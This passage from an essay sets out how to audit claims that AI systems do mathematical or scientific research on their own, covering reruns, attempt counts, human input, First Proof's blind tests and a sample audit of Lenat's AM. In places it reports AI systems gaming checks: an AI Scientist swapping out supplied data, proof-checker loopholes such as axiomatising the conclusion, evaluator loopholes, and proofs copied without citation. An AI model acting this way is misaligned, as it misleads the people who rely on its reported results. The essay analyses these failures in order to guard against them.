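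Code quality made surprisingly little difference. Gundersen and colleagues could usually work with code that was incomplete or badly documented, much as Moews could repair Stefferud's. However, two studies shared code only in a form outsiders could not read, and neither could be reproduced. Reproduction also failed for all five studies whose published description of the data did not match the version online.

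With only 22 studies, the exact percentages mean little. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful in other ways, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. But the broad pattern fits what happened with AM. Ritchie and Hanna could ask Lenat about the gaps in his thesis, but most readers of a paper can't question whoever wrote it. Gundersen and colleagues cite a larger study from 2019, in which Raff tried to rebuild methods from 255 papers without the original code. His success rate rose from 63.5 to 84 percent after he contacted the researchers.

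Running somebody's code successfully doesn't show that the code does what the paper says. Gundersen and colleagues make this point about modern research, and Stefferud's faulty chaining rule is a good example.

### Why current systems are harder to rerun

Outsiders have rerun a few autonomous AI researchers, mainly ones whose developers released the code. Beel and colleagues reran Sakana's original AI Scientist, and Luo and colleagues reran a later version. Both groups gave the systems new problems, so they tested whether the claimed abilities carried over to other work. They did not try to reproduce the papers Sakana had presented.

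The code alone is not enough to rerun such a system's work, because much of the system's ability comes from a language model that usually runs on a company's computers. Companies withdraw old models and never release others, such as the one Anthropic used to settle the invariant subspace problem. A newer model's success is weak evidence that an older one succeeded as reported, because the newer model may be better or its training text may include the published answer. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on models with private code and training data could be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

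Random variation is another obstacle. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different experiment. Luo and colleagues found that in four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist had replaced the data they supplied, so anyone who ran it once would have had an 80 percent chance of missing the problem.

The same difficulty makes it hard to refute a claim. If a system solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, ten reruns will all fail about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). It takes 14 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed 300 dollars per problem in their test on open Erdős problems, and at that rate 14 attempts would cost up to 4,200 dollars.

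Many announcements also omit the prompts and tools. Repeating Anthropic's enzyme search, for instance, would require the exact brief, the database, the agents' software and a lot of computing. Even then, the agents might pursue different side investigations and never look at the DNA beside the unusual enzyme, so a failed rerun would not show that the original account was wrong.

Logs are therefore useful even to someone who can rerun the system. Moews could tell that his software was working by comparing its output with the program's output, which Stefferud had printed in 1963. Without the original logs, a person who gets a different result from a current system can't tell where the two runs diverged.

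### Checking an answer without the system

Some results can be checked without any of this. Suppose a program outputs the claim that 8,633 is 89 × 97. Anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing what the program was or whether it still exists. Finding the factors can take longer, since someone who tries dividing by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) will only succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt.

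The factors can also be found with a shortcut. The next square above 8,633 is 93², or 8,649, and the difference is 16, or 4². So 8,633 is 93² − 4², which equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), or 89 × 97. A third possibility is that somebody started with 89 and 97, multiplied them together, and gave the program the answer. The product is the same in every case, so we can't tell from checking it which of these happened.

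The same is true of a formal proof. Anyone with the file for Anthropic's counterexample can run a proof checker on it without access to the model, but the result won't show who found the argument or how many attempts it took.

Claims about how well a system performs are harder to check than proofs. Lean can confirm the two proofs that GPT-6 Astra produced in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, but not the model's success rate of about 3 percent. To test that rate independently, somebody would have to run the model on all 68 problems again, at a cost of up to 20,400 dollars, and make sure it could not look up the two proofs.

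## How should a claim about an AI researcher be audited?

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their problems and their budget before running any model, so their success rate is easy to interpret. Usually, a company first announces a result from an AI researcher, and outsiders then try to find out how many attempts it took and what people did to help. In an audit, people other than the developers examine what the system did and what people did for it, then decide how much of the claim the evidence supports.

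### Eight steps

| Step | Evidence needed | Usual mistake | If developers withhold the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The system, task, cost, human help and success rate | One good result becomes a claim about the system | Read it as a claim about that result only |
| 2. Record human input | Every prompt, edit and choice, with dates | The record starts at the prompt that worked | Treat the result as joint work |
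| 3. Count attempts | Every problem and run, with costs | Trial runs go uncounted | Assume nothing about the success rate |
| 4. Search for earlier work | A specialist's search, with its sources and terms | People search only for the system's own wording | Call the result "not known to be new" |
| 5. Verify the result | A formal proof and a check of its statement, or new measurements | A correct proof answers the wrong question | Treat it as a conjecture |
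| 6. Remove or replace parts | Runs without the hint, or with another evaluator, scaffold or model | Developers test only problems the full system solved | Credit the whole set-up, including the people |
| 7. Try outsiders' problems | Results on every problem in a list fixed beforehand | The answers leak, or the problems suit the system | Limit the claim to the problems shown |
| 8. Have others rerun it | The same model, settings, tools and logs | A newer model takes the old one's place | Say that nobody has reproduced it |

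(A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that divides up the work, calls the model and checks its answers.)

Developers have to start recording human input and counting attempts before the first run, because both are very hard to reconstruct afterwards. The search for earlier work and the check of the result come next, because if the result is wrong or already published, the audit can end before anyone pays for reruns. The last three steps usually cost the most, and they matter mainly for claims about what the system can do.

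*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) has a useful template for the first step. It conjectures that some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. The developer should fill in each "some". A claim like "AI can do research mathematics" leaves nearly all of these details out. For the test on Erdős problems, the completed claim is that GPT-6 Astra, with up to 300 dollars per problem and no human guidance, settled 2 of 68 open problems chosen by a specialist, with proofs that Lean accepts.

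Attempts can be hard to count because the unit can change. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them.

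An auditor who relies on a proof checker should assume that the AI system will exploit any gap in the checking. A submission could prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that guards against all three. It compares the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and checks the whole proof again in a separate environment.

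### An uneven release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on an independent advisory group's recommendations when deciding how to release them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release.

OpenAI did well on the third step. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). With 372 successes, the success rate is about 9 percent. OpenAI counted only 63 percent of those as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6 percent, which is very high for open problems.

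Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For these, an auditor only has to check that the formal statement matches the problem. For a major new result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

The record of human input was much less complete. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, the prompts should be easy to publish, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten of the proofs. An auditor could confirm how those ten began but would have to rely on OpenAI's statement for the others.

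### Levels and interaction cards

A complete log can run to thousands of pages, so readers also need a summary. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposed two kinds of summary and applied them to results from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. One is a grade with a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance, loosely modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

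| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | People supplied the core mathematics, with minor help from AI |
| C | People and AI both contributed something essential |
| A | AI supplied the core mathematics without essential human intervention |
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a student exercise or competition |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal |
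| 3 | A major advance, of the kind the five leading journals publish |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Grading autonomy and importance separately makes it harder to pass off an autonomous result as an important one. Feng and colleagues graded Aletheia's solutions to three Erdős problems A0 and its solution to a fourth A1. Their best autonomous result, a paper on eigenweights (certain constants in arithmetic geometry), received an A2. They warned that level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to influential ones, so an A2 does not mean AI has caught up with mathematicians.

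The level a project receives depends on the scale used. Google DeepMind's Level A lets people pose the question and correct small errors. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) uses a different scale. At its highest level, a person still provides an idea and a plan that lists the approaches already tried and the promising directions, and the agent then works alone for hours or days. If that plan contained an essential idea, the same project would get only a C on Google DeepMind's scale. Anyone who announces a level should therefore name the scale.

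The other proposal is the human-AI interaction card, a short table that lists who did what, in order, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card has three exchanges. A person asked Aletheia to compute the constants for one family of mathematical groups, and it gave a fully correct solution. The person then asked about two more families, and Aletheia solved both with variations of the same method.

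Another card records a real collaboration. Two mathematicians asked Gemini Deep Think, the model Aletheia is built on, to prove an inequality about networks, and it did. They then asked Aletheia for a harder extension. It returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and the mathematicians worked out the details and simplified some of the proofs. "AI-assisted" would describe this paper too, but the card also shows who did which parts of the work.

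Cards take little work to make, and every announcement should have one. However, the published cards have no dates, and they start with a question that led to a result. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider effort to test models on research problems, and Feng and colleagues say the models made no autonomous progress on most of them. The researchers also chose the eigenweights question after an earlier model had solved a special case. Both facts are in the paper but not on the card. Two more lines would add them, one for the number of other problems tried and one for the reason for choosing this problem.

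Developers shouldn't be the only ones to assign the grades. Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in a problem's own field can judge its significance. The letter grade also needs an outside opinion, because the developer has an interest in getting an A.

### First Proof

Step seven is the hardest for a developer to do alone, because it depends on problems the developer didn't choose. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof to supply such problems. The project's opening paper, *First Proof* (2026), argues that an ideal test would use questions that came up in a mathematician's research and that the mathematician has solved but not posted online. The group released ten such problems, posted the answers online in encrypted form, and revealed the answers about a week later.

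Anyone could enter the first batch, and the organisers did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped. OpenAI claimed six solutions. According to Feng and colleagues, experts soon found a flaw in one and accepted the other five. The company admitted to human guidance but did not describe it in full. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a news report that describes several other entries as apparently the result of weeklong dialogues, checked by mathematicians. Entries made with human help can't establish what the systems do alone.

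Google DeepMind did better on disclosure. Its team pasted in the problems unchanged and reported two complete runs of Aletheia, each with a different base model. Most experts judged six problems solved when the better of the two answers to each problem was counted. One run solved four and the other five, so someone who runs the system once should expect slightly fewer than six.

For the second batch, the organisers ran everything themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

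1. Mathematicians supplied unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with AI systems, except under an arrangement that stopped providers from keeping the data, and not to work for AI companies during the project.
2. They tried the problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten that the organisers kept.
3. Developers handed over their code. The organisers ran it on their own cloud account with a limit of 24 hours and no further human input.
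4. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with two or three experts for each answer.
5. The organisers published the problems, proofs, grades, costs, code and logs.

Between them, the four systems solved seven problems. One proof impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry.

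The referees' reports also show why an audit needs separate checks for correctness and for use of earlier work. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that the mathematician Richard Schwartz had already settled. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Two of them reused its labels for points and lines without citing it. All three passed, because the rules did not let referees fail a correct and comprehensible proof over its citations.

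For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. Each score ran from −1 to 1, so that a wrong answer cost more than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of problems on which each system scored at least 0.5 for correctness:

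| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (submitted only 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026), in its announcement of the results, put the cost at 36 dollars for GPT-6 Astra and 1,888 dollars for ProofCouncil. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

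Kimi K3 was the only model in the test that anyone can download and keep for later reruns, and Humanize, which used it, solved nothing.

First Proof is the best existing model for step seven, but it covers only one stage of research. Its problems are precisely stated and known to have short proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Each batch is also small, and stops being private once the organisers publish the answers. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a later offline test of its own system on the third batch, with a language model grading the results. The paper acknowledges that the grader compared final statements with the published answers and did not review the proofs.

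Newer schemes avoid some of these limits by using open problems, which have no known answer to leak. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from OpenConjecture, a collection drawn from recent papers. Random sampling prevents anybody from picking problems that suit a system, although many of the conjectures may be of little interest. Adamczewski and Bloom instead relied on a specialist's taste. An audit could use both methods, the first to measure how often a system succeeds on ordinary problems and the second to test whether it can solve important ones.

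### What to take out

The third batch was also an informal test of scaffolds. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the model did alone, at about fifty times the cost, while MerLean solved three fewer than the model alone. Scaffolds can apparently hurt performance as well as help it, but with ten problems and one run per system, luck could explain either gap.

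Feng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving Gemini Deep Think the prompts for the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Without Aletheia's scaffold, and using about twice as much computing power per problem, Deep Think got 8 of them right. It failed on all three eigenweights prompts. This is decent evidence that the scaffold helps, but the choice of problems favoured Aletheia. Deep Think might have solved some of the hundreds that Aletheia had missed, but it wasn't tested on them. A fair comparison would run both systems on a sample of all 700 problems. In Chaudhuri's study, a basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean matched the full system's successes on Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

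If a prompt suggests an approach, the auditor can also run the system ten times with the suggestion and ten times without it. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems would be a good candidate for this test, because its brief named an enzyme family known for having interesting neighbours. The auditor could repeat the search with a brief that names a broader group of enzymes, or none. If the system was scored by a custom evaluator, the auditor should have somebody else write a second evaluator from the same description of the problem and use it to rescore the best results. A large drop in scores would suggest that the system had found a loophole in the first evaluator.

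### An audit of AM

Lenat's records are good enough to fill in most of the form for AM.

| Step | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A definition of "discovered" in a footnote | Clear, but weaker than most readers would assume |
| Human input | Three algorithms and over twenty names in the trace; no log of 600 hours of revision | "No help from the user" is false |
| Attempts | Lenat's tally of good and bad concepts; no number of complete runs | Success rate per run unknown |
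| Earlier work | Ramanujan's 1915 paper, which Lenat found later | No major result was new |
| Verification | Known proofs of the main theorems; a trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture | Mostly correct |
| Parts | Changes to Worths, task order and starting concepts | Role of individual heuristics untested |
| Outsiders' problems | A geometry trial that Lenat designed | Not done |
| Reruns | Recovered code, but no reported run | Not done, though now possible |

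The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lenat's. AM picked its own tasks and reached several well-known ideas about numbers, using concepts and rules that Lenat had chosen and some algorithms from its user. That was still remarkable in 1976. The run with equal starting Worths is some evidence that AM could repeat its discoveries, but Lenat ran that test himself, in the same field and with the same rules.

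The most useful fact Lenat left out is probably the number of complete runs, which he could have reported in one line. He reported human input better than OpenAI did in October 2026, because a reader can go through all 256 tasks and see many of the places where the user stepped in.

### What twenty reruns can establish

Suppose an auditor reruns a system 20 times on one problem and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The auditor can find the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

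(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 14 percent. How badly this damages the developer's claim depends on what the claim was:

| True success rate | Chance of 20 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

Suppose an auditor runs a system on a problem 20 times and it fails every time. If the developer said the system usually solves the problem, that claim was wrong about the version the auditor ran. The same result wouldn't count against a developer who reported one success in 100 attempts, because 20 failures in a row are likely at that rate.

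Now suppose the system succeeds once in the 20 runs. The obvious estimate is 5 percent, but the plausible range is very wide. To find its ends, the auditor allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. At the lower end, even one success would be surprising:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%

At the upper end, it would be surprising to see so few:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 25%

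If the auditor has ruled out leaks and hints, one success therefore shows that the system can solve the problem. But it is little evidence of whether the system will do so one time in four or one time in several hundred. For GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of ten problems in First Proof, the same method gives a success rate of about 35 to 93 percent, if the ten problems are typical of their kind.

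To show that a success rate is below 1 percent, an auditor would need 299 attempts with no successes. That would cost almost 90,000 dollars at 300 dollars per attempt, or about 1,100 dollars at the 3.60 dollars per problem that GPT-6 Astra cost in First Proof.

These calculations assume that the auditor sets the number of runs beforehand, keeps the settings the same and prevents one run from learning from another. They also measure luck on a single problem. Running the system once on each of twenty problems would show how broad its ability is, which is usually what a buyer or policymaker wants to know.

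### Who should look, and with what access?

Anyone with the right expertise can check a published proof or search for earlier work. Checking how many attempts were made and what humans contributed requires logs, and testing the system with parts removed requires a working copy. Only someone with access inside the company can search a model's training text for the answer or confirm that the logs include the failed runs.

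Two arrangements from late 2026 give outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

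Both companies set up these arrangements to assess safety, and the announcements don't commit the assessors to auditing discoveries. But the same access and right to publish would be useful for such audits. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, for instance, an embedded assessor could search the training data for the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, read every version of the brief, and report the findings without releasing the data or the brief.

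The other terms, on scope, redaction and delay, would need changes. The agreed scope has to include failed and abandoned runs, or the company could satisfy the assessor with a perfect record of the successful run. Redacting details of how a model works does little harm to an audit, but redacting the prompt could remove the main evidence. Delay also matters more, because the public will have made up its mind about a discovery months before a late report appears. The company could publish the audit with the announcement or state that one is under way.

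Safety assessors know about AI models but may not know about viruses or crystals. Embedded assessors could examine the logs and training data, while specialists in the field, chosen by someone other than the company, judge whether the result is new and correct. First Proof offers a reasonable way to pay for this. It accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies and spends some of the money on referees' research, but none on its editors or directors.

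### An author who can explain it

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has added a different kind of check for 2027. Every submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and how they relate to earlier work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible, AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. *Explaining the New Policies* says STOC added the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The *Call for Papers* also requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI.

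The video is evidence that a person understands the result and can take responsibility for it. It is weak evidence of who found the result, because an author can study a machine's proof for a week and then explain it well. But an author who has done that work is much more likely to notice if the proof answers the wrong question or repeats a known argument. An auditor of an AI researcher's results could ask for a live explanation, with questions from a specialist.

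### Is this too much to ask?

The later steps can take too much time and labor to be practical. Grading one batch of First Proof took thirty experts two days, and a laboratory experiment can take months to repeat. But the prompts and the number of runs, which announcements most often leave out, are among the easiest things to record. Even the second batch of First Proof, with four systems, used less than 35 dollars' worth of server time on top of the model fees.

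Companies also have legitimate secrets, including unreleased models and methods that competitors would copy. They can show these to an auditor in confidence. They could also adapt First Proof's idea of posting encrypted answers, and post an encrypted log of a run on the day it ends. An auditor who is later shown the log can confirm that nobody has edited it since. If a company still refuses, its claim may be true, but it is only as strong as the public evidence. A formal proof, for example, may be very strong evidence that a result is correct but almost no evidence that the AI worked autonomously.

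Credit for joint work can't be divided exactly, and an audit shouldn't try. Lenat's 60/40 split was less informative than a list of his edits would have been. An auditor can establish, for example, that a person suggested a certain approach on a certain day, and that the system succeeded in six of ten runs with the suggestion and in none without it. Readers can then decide what to call the person's contribution.

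The full audit is stricter than the scrutiny human scientists usually face, but it applies only when a developer claims that a system can do research reliably or alone. Other people will use that claim to decide what to buy, whom to hire and how to regulate. The developer is more like the maker of a medical test than a scientist, and a test maker has to report how often the test is wrong as well as describe a patient it diagnosed correctly.

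### A shorter audit

Most uses of AI in research support much smaller claims. A mathematician who used a model to prove one lemma is claiming only that the lemma is true and, perhaps, new. A few lines in the paper are enough:

- the model, the date and the prompts that mattered
- roughly how many attempts it took
- what people changed or added
- where they looked for earlier work, and under what terms
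- who or what checked the proof

A claim that the system worked alone also needs a full dated record and runs without hints. To claim that the system can do such work again, researchers need a count of all runs, including failures, as well as reruns and tests on problems chosen by outsiders. They can add these steps later if they kept the failed runs and can still use the same model.
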